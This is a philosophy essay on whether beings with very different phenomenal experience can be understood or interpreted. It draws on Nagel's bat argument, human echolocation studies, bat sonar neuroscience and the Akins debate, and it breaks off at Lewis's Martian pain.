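# Whether a very different phenomenal experience makes another being impossible to understand or interpret

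## The question and the terms it needs

A person who lives with a dog usually knows when it wants to go out, because it walks to the door and looks back and forth between the door and its owner. But the owner does not know what smelling is like for the dog. When the dog spends a full minute sniffing a lamp post, the owner can see that a smell is holding its attention but can say almost nothing about how the smell seems to the dog.

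What else might this ignorance keep us from understanding? Some beings, on this planet or elsewhere, may have experiences much further from ours than a dog's are. Perhaps we could not work out how such a being or its experience is structured, or make sense of what it believes, wants and feels. We would then be unable to understand it at all.

Research supports both halves of the dog case. Worsley and O'Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, asked owners to film the everyday communication of 37 pet dogs. "Open the door" was one of the four most frequent requests. Dogs at the door used ten different gestures. The most common by far was turning the head between the person and the thing the dog wanted, which the researchers counted 117 times, followed by pawing, at 36. Where owners labelled their own clips, the researchers' labels matched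 theirs in 97.6% of cases, though both could still be wrong about the dog.

*The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* (Kowalczyk-Jabłońska, Jundziłł-Bogusiewicz and Kaleta, 2026) reports that a dog has 125 to 300 million olfactory receptors, against about 5 million in a human. A sniffing dog diverts about 10 to 15% of the incoming air to the tissue that detects odours, and breathes out mainly through slits at the sides of the nostrils, so that the outgoing air does not sweep the odour away. The air in one nostril does not mix with the air in the other, which helps the dog to tell where a smell is coming from. A nerve tract also runs from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first station for smell, to the visual cortex. An owner could learn all of this and still not know what smelling is like for the dog. Dogs also have roughly 1,000 types of working olfactory receptor and humans an estimated 400, but according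 to *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* it remains unclear how that difference affects what each can smell.

### Experience, character and point of view

Phenomenal experience is experience in the sense that there is something it is like to have it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase. His paper *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) asks what it is like for a bat to find its way by echolocation. Attempts to define phenomenal experience in other words, such as the "felt" or "subjective" side of the mind, tend to be circular, so Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines it by example. It includes sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. It excludes the release of growth hormone, knowledge a person is not using, such as their own postcode while they are fast asleep, and an intention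 to retire at 65 that has not crossed their mind for months.

Phenomenal character is what a particular experience is like for the one who has it. Tasting coffee and tasting tea are both phenomenal experiences, but they differ in character. A being's point of view, as the term is used here, is the set of kinds of experience it can have. Most people's point of view includes seeing red and feeling an itch, even when they don't itch, but not echolocation.

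Philosophers also use Ned Block's term "access consciousness" to mean that information is available for reasoning and controlling action. A dog that uses a scent to find a ball has access to information about the scent. That access is conceptually distinct from what the scent is like for the dog, but it may still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares this to fever, which is distinct from influenza but can still be a sign of it.

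Whether a being has any experience at all is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "Distribution Question" (which animals besides humans are conscious?) from a "Phenomenological Question" (what, if anything, are their experiences like?). Someone who doubts that a bee feels anything is raising the Distribution Question. The question here is whether, if a creature does have experiences and they are very unlike ours, we could still understand or interpret it.

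The privacy of experience supports, at most, doubt about what an animal's experience is like. Doubt about whether the animal has any experience also requires the assumption that experience explains no behaviour except talk. If pain, for instance, has typical effects on what an animal does, an observer can infer the pain from those effects, and perhaps some of what the pain is like.

### What "very different" can mean

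Researchers have no standard vocabulary for the forms that nonhuman experience might take, so any list of how it can differ from human experience is provisional. At least four differences are worth distinguishing.

An experience can have a new quality in a familiar arrangement. A mild example is a shade of blue that someone has never seen. In a more extreme example, a being sees a full range of colours that resemble and contrast with each other exactly as ours do, but none of them looks like any colour we know.

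Experience can also differ in its number of dimensions. Human colour experience has three: hue, saturation and brightness. Birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, sensitive to ultraviolet, and *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* describes it as adding a dimension to their colour space. This gives birds more nonspectral colours, which no single wavelength of light can produce. Purple is the human example, since it takes red and blue light together. A bird might also see ultraviolet-with-red and ultraviolet-with-green, and the field experiments in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* showed that hummingbirds can tell a variety of nonspectral colours apart. The experiments show only that the birds can discriminate these colours. It is reasonable to infer that their experience has an extra dimension, but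 a different eye does not guarantee a wildly different experience. The jackdaw paper also describes birds and humans as similar in their abilities to perceive colour.

One being may lack a whole kind of experience that another has. The famous examples are senses that humans lack, like echolocation, but a being might also lack experiences that humans have. It might never feel pain, or never be aware of itself as a character in the story of its own life, which may be a uniquely human form of self-awareness according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is not obvious that an extra sense would make a being harder to interpret than a missing feeling would.

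Lastly, experience may be organised differently in time, or be less unified. According to *Canine Olfaction*, because smells linger, a dog's nose picks up signals from the past, such as traces of prey or enemies, and builds up an image of the surroundings across time. The physiology does not settle whether a fox that passed yesterday seems past to the dog or faintly present. Experience is unified when everything a being experiences at one moment belongs to a single experience. A person who watches a trumpeter and hears the trumpet has one experience that includes both. We can at least state the possibility of a creature that has visual and auditory experiences at the same time, with nothing it is like to have the two together.

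### Four achievements

"Understanding" another being can mean any of four achievements, and most of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

To imagine an experience is to call to mind something close to its phenomenal character. A dog's owner cannot do this for the dog's sense of smell, or can do it only by imagining a stronger human sense of smell, which might be nothing like the dog's.

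A structural description of an experience states how the experience is organised but leaves out its particular quality. For example, orange is more like red than like green. Without the colour names, the remaining fact is that one item is closer to a second than to a third, which a person blind from birth can understand. A structural description of smell in dogs would give the number of dimensions in which smells vary for them and state which odours are close together. Much of this description does not exist yet, because few studies have thoroughly explored how finely dogs discriminate smells. But people can understand a possible fact without having evidence for it. Nobody will ever know whether the number of sparrows in London at noon on 1 January 1900 was odd, yet everybody understands what it would mean for the number to be odd. Claims about alien experience often require that we be unable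 to grasp a fact, which is a stronger claim than that we lack evidence for it.

Explaining how a being works is another separate task. A reader with no sense of smell could follow every step of Kowalczyk-Jabłońska and colleagues' account of how a dog smells. An odour molecule binds to a receptor protein on a nerve cell in the nose, which sets off chemical reactions that open channels in the cell's membrane. Charged particles flow in, and if they change the cell's voltage enough, the cell fires. Cells with the same type of receptor send their signals to the same small clusters in the olfactory bulb, so each odour activates its own pattern of clusters, which the brain uses to identify it.

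Interpretation, finally, means assigning beliefs, desires, emotions or meanings to a being so that its behavior makes sense and can be predicted. The owner thinks that the dog wants to go out and that it expects a person can open the door. The owner can then predict that the dog will go through if the door opens, and will probably start again, perhaps with a paw, if the owner stays on the sofa. A being is uninterpretable if no such assignment available to us would make sense of what it does. This is a strong condition, and a being doesn't meet it just because we often misread it or because nobody has yet spent much time watching it.

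The owner can interpret the dog without having heard of the olfactory bulb, and an anatomist who knows the bulb in detail could still misread the dog at the door. With dogs, then, being good at one of these things does not make someone good at another. The argument below is about whether the same would be true for a being much less like us.

### The argument

A thing's constitution is what it consists of and how its parts fit together. In "we could not know its constitution", "its" may refer to the experience or to the being. An experience's constitution includes its qualities, its dimensions and whatever binds them into one experience. A being's constitution includes its body, its sense organs and its nervous system, or whatever serves the same function. A full account of the being might still leave its experience unexplained. Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, wrote in 2012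 that "the explanatory gap is as wide as ever", referring to the gap between what science can establish about bodies and brains and the experience that goes with them.

The argument runs as follows.

1. The being's phenomenal experience is very different from ours.
2. So we cannot imagine its experience.
3. So we cannot understand its constitution.
4. So we cannot interpret the being.

Few people would state the claim this bluntly, but it is a serious concern. Roden (2011), a philosopher, considers posthumans, the technologically altered successors of present-day humans, whose phenomenology might not be human at all. Roden argues that if this made them impossible for us to understand, familiar ethical frameworks could neither take account of values outside their scope nor give up the duty to do so. Roden also considers an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who questioned whether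 the idea of a radically alien conceptual scheme or language is intelligible. Nagel's work is the natural place to start in defending step 2, but not every later step should be credited to Nagel. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel rejects the reading on which a bat's experience is wholly unknowable to us, calling it a serious misrepresentation.

Each "so" in the argument relies on an unstated premise. The step from very different experience to unimaginable experience assumes that we cannot imagine experiences far beyond our own point of view. How far beyond it we would have to go depends on the kind of difference, since an unseen shade of blue is much closer to our own experience than an unknown sense is. Nagel's argument about bats is the main one to examine for this step.

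The move to step 3 assumes that we cannot understand the constitution of something we cannot imagine. If "constitution" means the make-up of the being, the relevant evidence is what biologists have learned about animals whose senses we do not share. If it means the make-up of the experience, the question is how much a purely structural description can convey to someone who could never have the experience, and how much it leaves out.

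Step 4 needs the premise that an interpreter must know how the other being, or its experience, is constituted. The argument can also skip step 3. If we interpret others only by imagining ourselves in their place, a failure of imagination would block interpretation directly, however much anatomy we knew. Refuting step 3 would therefore not be enough to defeat the argument.

Both routes to step 4 also assume some connection between what a being experiences and what it does. T. H. Huxley denied this in 1874, holding that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. If he was right, a being would behave the same way however strange its experience was. William James answered in 1890 that pleasure and pain match an animal's biological needs too closely for feelings to have no effects. For example, burning hurts and breathing is not agony. If James was right, strange experience could show up as strange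 behaviour, but we would also expect an evolved creature's feelings to bear some relation to what helps and harms it, which an observer can often find out.

Philosophical work on what interpretation requires bears most directly on step 4, along with the record of people who interpret animals. These include ethologists, who study animal behaviour professionally, and pet owners, who generally interpret dogs and cats well enough. The record is limited as a test because a dog is a mammal that gets hungry, tired and frightened as its owner does, and the owner may be relying on these similarities without noticing. Invertebrates share much less of this with us, and an imagined alien might share none of it, so the argument has to cover those cases too.

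## Nagel's argument from the bat

In his 1974 paper, Nagel used the bat mainly to argue that nobody yet understands how an experience could be a physical process. Creatures with quite different senses could all come to understand a physical event such as a bolt of lightning. But if only creatures of a certain kind can grasp what an experience is like, it is hard to see how a physical description could capture it. Nagel did not conclude from this that experiences are not physical.

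People have since used the bat as the standard example of a mind whose experience outsiders cannot imagine, so it bears on step 2 of the argument, the move from very different experience to unimaginable experience. Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so few readers would doubt that they have experiences, as some might with wasps or flounders. He also had bats close by, since they nested in the woodwork of his country house in Pennsylvania and occasionally got lost at dusk and ended up indoors.

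### Why imagination falls short

A hunting bat sends out rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain compares them with their echoes. The bat can then judge an object's distance, size, shape, movement and texture with a precision that Nagel compares to that of human vision. He claims that sonar does not work like any sense we have, and that we have no reason to think that having it is like anything we can experience or imagine.

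The argument for the claim about imagination starts from the premise that we imagine things using material from our own experience. Someone who has eaten lemons and chocolate can make a reasonable attempt at imagining a chocolate-covered lemon before trying one. Nagel says he cannot imagine what bat sonar is like in the same way, whether by adding to his present experience, subtracting from it, modifying it, or combining these changes. This does not prove that nobody could, so the argument depends on readers trying it, failing, and agreeing that trying harder would not help. The same methods might well work for smaller differences, such as an unseen shade of blue.

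Nagel argues that picturing oneself as a bat does not show what it is like for a bat to be a bat. If he imagines having webbed arms, flying about at dusk catching insects in his mouth, and spending the day upside down in an attic, he learns only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. A sighted person who wears a blindfold for an afternoon learns what that is like for a sighted person, but makes a similar mistake if they think they now know what it is like to have been blind from birth.

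If Nagel gradually turned into a bat, the resulting creature would have a bat's experiences. But nothing in Nagel's present make-up lets him imagine those experiences in advance.

Saying that sonar is like hearing, only sharper, does not answer Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. He explains in a footnote that "what it is like" means how things are for the creature itself, not what the experience resembles. A resemblance could still help us form some idea of the experience, so it matters whether sonar resembles any human sense.

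Nagel's remaining premise is that we can know what another's experience is like only if we are similar enough to them to adopt their point of view. He thinks one person can know that another has toothache, and know quite well what toothache is like, because this similarity lets them understand "she has toothache" from the inside as well as from the outside.

Nagel says that other people and other species can fall anywhere on a continuum of distance from us. We understand even other people only partially, and we may still partially understand very different species, though less well. Someone who can roughly take up the bat's point of view will have a rough conception of its experience. So the argument gives us reason to expect less success with more distant beings, but it doesn't establish a point beyond which experience becomes unimaginable. We have to look at a particular being to judge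 how distant it is.

### What Nagel allows

Nagel says we can form only a "schematic" conception of a bat's experience. From the animal's structure and behaviour, we can infer that sonar lets it perceive what lies ahead in three dimensions, that it feels some sort of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that it has other senses closer to our own. But we cannot conceive the specific character of any of these experiences, including the hunger.

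This is a large concession, because someone who knows that a bat is hungry, has detected a moth ahead and is afraid of the owl in the barn can already make sense of much of what the bat does in a night.

There is a similar gap between people. Nagel's example is someone deaf and blind from birth, whose experience is inaccessible to him, as his presumably is to them. Neither has any reason to doubt that the other's experience has a definite character. This example may be more useful here than the bat, because we know how deaf and blind people and others communicate. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, learned language by touch, and people who could see and hear understood her very well. But Keller shared a human body and human needs with the people around her, while a bat's body and needs are only partly like ours.

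Nagel also sees no comparable obstacle to studying the bat's body. Human scientists can learn about bat neurophysiology without imagining the bat's experience. By the same reasoning, Nagel says, a sufficiently intelligent bat or a Martian could learn more about the human brain than we know. The philosopher Kathleen Akins later drew on bat neurophysiology to question how much such science leaves out.

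Nagel imagines intelligent Martians, totally different from us, who try to form a conception of what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make this impossible. They might then decide that there is nothing precise that it is like to be us, and that they can credit us with only a few general types of mental state, perhaps perception and appetite. We know they would be wrong, because we know what being human is like and how specific it is. We are in much the same position with bats, so our failure to conceive of a bat's experience is no reason to think that the experience is vague or missing.

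The Martian case is effective because it is one where we can check the answer. But the mistake it warns against is about what exists. Nagel doesn't say whether the Martians could predict what a person will do on finding the fridge empty. If they have the concept of appetite, they could presumably begin to predict this.

Nagel then makes a more general claim, that there may be facts humans could never state or comprehend, however long the species lasted. This realism later put him at odds with Davidson. Nagel draws a comparison with transfinite numbers, the infinite numbers that the mathematician Georg Cantor described in the nineteenth century. They would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor could discover them. The comparison shows that there can be facts for which nobody happens to have the concepts, but a case like the bat is needed to suggest that there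 are facts for which no human could have them.

### Whether Nagel thinks bats are unknowable

Readers have often taken Nagel to mean that science can tell us nothing about what it is like to be an animal. Carolyn Ristau's biography of Donald Griffin covers the zoologist who co-discovered bat sonar and founded cognitive ethology, the study of animal awareness and mental experiences. *Précis of "Birds, Bats and Minds"* (Ristau, 2024), in the journal *Animal Sentience*, lists assumptions that Griffin thought had inhibited scientists, including prejudice against "lower" animals and Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science. Griffin thought scientists could look for signs of consciousness in the brain, in how flexibly animals meet new challenges, and in their communication, which he considered a potential "window" on their minds.

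Nagel called Ristau's account of him a serious misrepresentation. He says that what Griffin and others have discovered about bats' experiences is just what he had in mind when he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. He also had a personal reason to object, because he had long conversations with Griffin about bats and animal consciousness while visiting Rockefeller University in 1973–74. By his account, these conversations led to Griffin's book *The Question of Animal Awareness*.

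In the preface to the 2024 edition of the paper, Nagel says he meant that science has to expand to include consciousness. Some people had misread him as placing consciousness beyond scientific understanding altogether because he had placed it beyond the objective physical sciences.

But Nagel's own wording has varied. In a 1974 footnote, he says he is not claiming that the bat's experience is unknowable, only that nobody can conceive of it without taking up the bat's point of view. In the 2024 preface, he says that we "didn't and couldn't know" how the bat's experience was for the bat. The two statements are compatible if we can know the general type of the experience but not its specific character. Still, it is easy to see how readers came away with the stronger claim that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat.

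### Human sonar

The premise that sonar works like no human sense is false as Nagel states it, because some people echolocate. He partly concedes this in the same footnote, where he says that blind people can detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane, and that perhaps someone who knew what that was like could roughly imagine the much finer sonar of a bat.

Sighted people can echolocate too. In *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) argued that echolocation is a normal part of human perception and that there is something it is like to do it. Their later chapter, *Human Echolocation*, reviews the experiments, beginning with one that Michael Supa and colleagues ran in 1944. Blind and sighted people walked towards a large board, said when they first noticed it, and then got as close as they could without touching it. The blind participants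 noticed the board from several feet away and stopped within a few inches of it. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants were about as accurate. The experimenters then took away the sound in stages by having participants walk in socks, then with their ears stopped, and finally with noise playing into their ears. With the noise playing, everybody walked into the board every time.

In later experiments, blindfolded sighted people did better than chance at telling a triangle, a square and a circle apart by sound. Schwitzgebel tried this himself and got nine out of ten right.

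People who detect a board by its echo do not necessarily experience the echo. One of Supa's blind participants was convinced that he felt obstacles on the skin of his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He gave up this belief after a long series of trials and several collisions. The belief was once so common among blind people that the ability was called "facial vision".

Schwitzgebel and Gordon suggest walking slowly towards a wall with closed eyes while repeating "hello", and they expect most people to hear the wall getting closer. One could object that people hear only a change in their own voice and infer the wall. If somebody throws a blanket over a speaker's head, listeners hear the voice change, but it would be odd to say that they hear the blanket. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that there is no sharp line between things that make sound and things that reflect it, and that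 we certainly see objects that only reflect light. I find the objection harder to dismiss than this reply suggests, and Schwitzgebel seems to as well. He ends the chapter by admitting that he isn't sure he hears the desk and the wall in his own office.

Echolocators disagree about what echolocation feels like. In long interviews with one researcher, eight blind people described sensing that something was present or that a space was open or closed, a sensation distinct from both hearing and pressure on the face.

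Blind people with years of practice can echolocate very precisely. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight who had used mouth clicks daily for more than three years. Each stood in an echo-dampened room and clicked at a wooden disk, then blocked their ears and hummed while an experimenter moved it. They then clicked again and said whether the disk was closer or farther away. On average they could detect a change of about 3 cm when the disk was 50 cm away and about 7 cm when it was 150 cm away. At the longer distance, they did about equally well with a small disk and a large one.

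People vary more in how well they can judge an object's direction. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2026), four blind experts and 21 untrained sighted people listened through earphones to synthetic clicks with simulated echoes from an object a metre away, then said whether it was to the left or the right. The three experts who had been blind since their first year scored between 88% and 99.5%. The sighted group averaged 52%, no better than chance (50%). The fourth expert, who went blind at 14, scored only 56.5%, although he teaches echolocation and uses it well in daily life. Sitting still and listening to clicks he hadn't made may have deprived him of much of what he normally relies on.

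Human sonar is much poorer at shape. Teng, Danforth and colleagues (2024), in *Object recognition via echoes*, had people click at an object on a table and then pick it out by touch from a pair. Five blind experts, each with an estimated 10,000 or more hours of practice, chose correctly 61.7% of the time with everyday objects and 56.7% with shapes made of toy bricks, where guessing would again give 50%. Thirteen sighted people beat chance only with the everyday objects. When the researchers briefly showed sighted people pictures of the brick shapes, the pictures had to be very blurred before performance fell to the level of the echolocators.

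Human echolocation is real but coarse, and even where it works like a bat's, the experience may be different. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two blind experts while they listened to recordings of their own clicks. Adding the echoes increased activity in the calcarine cortex, which processes vision in sighted people, but made no difference in the auditory cortex. In bats, according to the neuroscientist James Simmons, the representations are intrinsically auditory. The timing of neural responses to calls and echoes directly affects what the bat perceives, and bats do not seem to convert this information into a vision-like spatial display. The study scanned only two experts, and a scan does not show what an experience is like, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about treating an expert's experience of echolocation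 as a fainter version of the bat's.

Some people echolocate, and a person who knows what that is like may have a rough conception of the bat's experience, as Nagel's footnote allows. This qualifies his premise about bats but doesn't defeat his general argument, because he could have used a sense that humans don't have in any form, such as the electric sense of some fish.

Research shows that the limits of imagination can move. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, to echolocate in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The sighted participants reported no earlier experience of it. Both groups improved considerably, and some people came to perform about as well as experts. Neither age nor blindness limited how fast they learned. So echolocation had belonged to their point of view all along, but they could not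 have discovered that by imagination alone.

### What bats know about us

In a 2018 article in *Skeptic*, the philosopher Colin McGinn reverses Nagel's question by inventing a bat philosopher, Tim Nigel, whose species hears only one pitch. Nigel has some idea of human hearing because he can hear, but he cannot grasp what it is like to hear a melody. He concludes that a creature can have the concept of a type of experience only if it has had that type of experience. He applies this to the rest of the mind, arguing that a being that had never been angry could not fully know what anger is, though it could know about anger's causes and effects.

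McGinn argues in a later essay, *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, that real bats do know this in part. Humans have no sense that bats lack, so bats are acquainted with the basic character of seeing, hearing and the other human senses. But they do not know what it is like to do logic, mathematics or philosophy.

The "yes" depends on a thin notion of knowledge, since a bat that can see has experience it could use to understand human sight but may never have had the thought that a human sees anything. Counting senses also misses differences within a sense, such as an extra dimension of colour. McGinn accepts part of this in reply to a reader, saying that knowledge of what it is like comes in degrees and that we do not fully know what it is like to be a cat.

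The "no" is more interesting for the question of interpretation. Having similar sensations is not enough to make sense of what someone is doing. Even if McGinn is right and a bat is familiar with every kind of sensation that a person has, it still could not understand why the person is filling in a tax return.

### How much of the argument Nagel supports

Nagel's argument supports step 2, that we cannot imagine the being's experience, if the step is about the experience's specific character and allows for degrees. In one passage he goes further and says that if there are conscious beings on other planets, even our most general terms for experience, such as "pain" and "hunger", will probably not fit some of them. He offers little argument for this, and the bat example cannot support it, because those terms do apply to bats.

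Nagel gives much less support to step 3, that we cannot understand the being's constitution. If "constitution" means the body and nervous system, he says that we can understand it. If it means the constitution of the experience, he thinks that we may never fully understand it but might be able to describe some of its structure.

Nagel does not support step 4, that we cannot interpret the being. The 1974 paper does not explain what it takes to make sense of another creature's behavior, and some of what it says counts against the step. Nagel thinks we can ascribe fear and hunger to a bat without being able to imagine how they feel to it. He also argues that we could ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. We could then interpret the robots even though they had no experience for us to imagine. Nagel adds that such robots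 may be impossible, so this example alone is only weak evidence against step 4.

In a second essay in the 2024 edition, Nagel says that we can have shared, public concepts of mental states only because those states have familiar causes and effects. Dehydration, for example, typically makes an animal thirsty, and thirst makes it drink. A being whose states had no such connections with injury, need or action would be very hard to interpret, even if its experiences felt exactly like ours.

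## Understanding how an unfamiliar perceiver is built

Nagel accepted that we can understand the body and nervous system of a being whose experience we cannot imagine. Bats are a good test case because people cannot hear most of the calls that bats use for sonar.

In the eighteenth century, Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats with covered eyes still flew fast without hitting anything. Louis Jurine then plugged bats' ears, and they collided with obstacles. Bats therefore needed their ears to find their way, but nobody could hear what they might be listening for. The physiologist Hamilton Hartridge eventually proposed that bats make calls too high for human ears and listen to the echoes. His proposal could not be tested for about two decades, until G. W. Pierce invented an ultrasound detector and used it with Donald Griffin to confirm the idea (Beetz and Hechavarría, 2022, *Neural Processing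 of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats*). These researchers discovered a sense by plugging ears and building an instrument, without having to imagine what it is like to have that sense.

### From the call to the echo

A big brown bat's call sweeps down from about 100 kHz to 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. Its wavelengths, from 0.34 to 1.7 cm, are short enough for the sound to bounce off an insect. But such high sounds fade quickly in air, so sonar works only over a few metres. Beetz and Hechavarría compare each echo to a frame of a film. A bat that needs more detail calls more often, and some bats make more than 200 calls a second just before they catch their prey.

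An echo from the left is louder in a bat's left ear and reaches it slightly sooner, though the bat's head is so small that the time difference may not be much use. To judge how high up an object is, the bat relies on the shape of its outer ears. Sound bounces off their folds and partly cancels itself out at frequencies that depend on the object's height.

The bat judges distance from the delay between its call and the echo. The sound travels out and back, so the delay is twice the distance divided by the speed of sound. At 343 metres per second, an echo from an object 1 m away returns after about 5.8 milliseconds. If the object moves 1 cm further away, the delay grows by about 58 microseconds. Researchers recorded a whole approach by swinging a bat on a pendulum towards an acrylic wall. According to *Temporal tuning in the bat auditory cortex is sharper*, the delay fell from 22.8 to 1.1 milliseconds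 as the distance fell from 388 cm to 19 cm.

Other researchers have used virtual objects to measure the smallest difference in distance that bats notice. When a bat calls, a loudspeaker plays the echo that a real object would have returned. *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?* reports a threshold of 4.16 cm, or about 243 microseconds of echo delay.

Some bats also measure speed. When a bat flies towards a wall, the echo comes back at a higher pitch than the call because of the Doppler shift, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. A bat that calls at 60 kHz while flying at 5 metres per second receives an echo at 60 × (343 + 5)/(343 − 5), or about 61.8 kHz. Physics Today (1980) explained, with a theory that also applies to radar, that a steady tone shows this shift well but is worse than a sweep for timing. The mustached bat's call is a long steady tone that ends in a short downward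 sweep. Its ears are more sensitive at the pitch of the returning tone than at the pitch of the outgoing one, which keeps the call from drowning out the echo, according to *Conjugating time and frequency*. Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1* describes some areas of the bat's cortex that process the delay of the sweep and others that process the Doppler shift.

### Neurons that measure delay

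Some neurons in a bat's auditory cortex fire most when an echo follows a call by a particular delay. *Evolution of the heteroharmonic strategy for target-range computation* explains that researchers find these neurons by playing pairs of calls and echoes with different delays and counting how often a neuron fires at each delay.

Such a neuron has to compare two sounds that arrive several milliseconds apart. On the usual model for bats that call in sweeps, each sound first inhibits the neuron, which then rebounds into brief excitation when the inhibition ends. Louder sounds inhibit it for longer, so the rebound takes longer after the call than after the quieter echo. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds after a call but only 6 after an echo. If the echo arrives 4 milliseconds after the call, the two rebounds coincide and the neuron fires. At other delays they don't coincide, and neither is strong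 enough alone to make the neuron fire.

Beetz and Hechavarría point out that this can't be the full explanation, because some neurons prefer a particular delay even when the call and the echo are equally loud. They suggest that each sound briefly excites the neuron before inhibiting it, so the rebound from the call can coincide with the first excitation from the echo. Testing this would require recording from inside neurons in these bats' auditory cortex, which nobody had done when they wrote.

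In many bat species, these neurons are arranged across the cortex by the echo delay they respond to most strongly, from long to short. When researchers played the sounds of an approach flight to an anaesthetised fruit bat, a wave of activity moved along this map as the object in the recording came closer. The wave did not appear when they played the same pairs of calls and echoes separately and in random order.

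### Whether a bat perceives objects

In her 1993 essay "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?", Kathleen Akins asked how much findings like these reveal about a bat's experience. They support some modest conclusions. An animal that can't detect infrared light doesn't have experiences that depend on detecting it, and an animal that can tell red from green probably experiences the two colours differently. But Akins also drew a much more surprising conclusion, which Allen-Hermanson sets out and criticises in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*.

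Akins imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", at a control panel inside the bat. Dials show the target's distance and direction, the bat's own speed, and whether the target is suitable prey. These dials correspond to real regions of the bat's auditory cortex. Akins then argues that the bat does not need a pilot, because a few simple rules could connect the dials directly to the wings. One such rule could turn the bat sharply upwards whenever something large looms ahead.

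She has several reasons for thinking a bat might work like this. Bats follow a set routine when they hunt. Their neurons respond only to narrow features of a sound. Bats also seem to drop information once they no longer need it, so in the last moments of a chase a bat knows the range of its target very precisely but probably little else.

A bat like this could catch a moth without ever representing it as an object that still exists when no echo is coming from it and that is distinct from another moth just like it. Akins concludes that sonar is probably not "an experience of a world of objects and properties" and that the bat may have no point of view at all. By "point of view" she means a conception of the world as containing particular objects, which is more than a range of possible experiences.

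Daniel Dennett took Akins's work to suggest that there might be nothing it is like to be a bat. Akins herself took no stand on that question and admitted to being disappointed by how little she had learned about the bat's subjective state. Even if a bat represents no objects, concluding that it has no experience requires a theory on which experience depends on representing objects. But someone waking from an anaesthetic may feel cold, sick and dazzled before perceiving any particular object.

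Allen-Hermanson is willing to grant a theory of this kind and argues that bats do represent objects. Bats' narrowly tuned neurons don't count against this claim, because humans have such neurons too. Some neurons in our visual system respond only to edges at a certain angle, yet we still see tables. Later stages of processing can combine simple inputs in complex ways.

Bats also do not forget as quickly as Akins suggests. A bat takes only about half a second to go from detecting an insect to catching it, so it does not have much to remember. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps making the calls it uses for the final attack or returns to those it uses for an approach, as if it still had that moth in mind. A creature following a rigid script would go back to searching. Akins knew about this behaviour and conceded that bats "are not genuinely boring". In another experiment, bats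 changed their flight paths and calls when an experimenter put an obstacle in their usual corridor. The changes faded with time, presumably because the bats had learned where the obstacle was.

Akins also generalises from sonar to the whole bat, but bats can see too. Early laboratory studies may have underrated their eyesight by testing them in ordinary room light, which seems to dazzle them. In dim light, partly deafened little brown bats could steer by sight around strings 2 mm thick. Field studies suggest that bats find their way home by landmarks such as clumps of trees and fences. In one study, a blindfolded bat wandered about, apparently lost, until it met a sighted bat and followed it out of view. Allen-Hermanson suggests that bats might still have visual experience even if sonar turned out to involve none.

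Allen-Hermanson underrates sonar by limiting it to a few dozen centimetres, but the point about vision still holds. In *It's not black or white*, Boonman, Bar-On and colleagues (2013) compared the two senses in two bat species. Sonar was better for detecting small insects, even when there was some light, and vision was better for tracking distant parts of the landscape. They hypothesise that bats constantly combine the two.

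An experiment with virtual objects gives more direct evidence of what sonar represents. Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues (2007), in *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, trained three bats to tell two such objects apart by their echoes. They then added versions of each object at four other sizes, from two-thirds to one and a half times the original. A larger object returns a louder and longer echo, so a bat that had just memorised two sounds should have struggled. One bat classified all eight new versions correctly more often than chance, the second did so for six, and the third for three. A computer program that compared the patterns of sound could not do the task reliably. The researchers also recorded from 109 sites in the cortex of anaesthetised bats, and 14 of these responded to the structure of at least one object regardless of its size.

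Some newer evidence fits Akins's view better. In *First come, first served*, Beetz, Kössl and Hechavarría (2026) played bats sequences of calls, each followed by echoes from two or three objects at different distances. Most of the neurons they recorded from in the auditory cortex responded to the first echo and responded little to the others, even when a later echo was louder. So the cortex may register the nearest object and filter out much of the scene behind it. But the bats were anaesthetised, so they could not choose what to attend to, and neurons in the midbrain process several echoes at once.

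Bats probably do represent objects. Recognising the same shape at different sizes doesn't amount to telling one moth from an identical one, but other behaviour comes closer to what Akins requires. Some bats remember which individuals have shared food with them, and Akins herself notes that bats can find their own young in a crowded roost. The two philosophers disagree about how bats hunt, remember and see, which people can investigate without being able to imagine what sonar is like.

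### Martian pain and mad pain

Biologists who study bats have a large advantage because bats have neurons, like every other animal whose brain biologists had already studied. A more unfamiliar being might not have neurons.

David Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" describes a Martian with a hydraulic mind, which works by moving fluid between inflatable cavities. If you pinch the Martian's skin, many small cavities in his feet fill up. He then groans, writhes, cannot concentrate, and tries to make you stop and never do it again. Lewis thinks it obvious that the Martian could be in pain, although nothing in his body resembles a human nerve.

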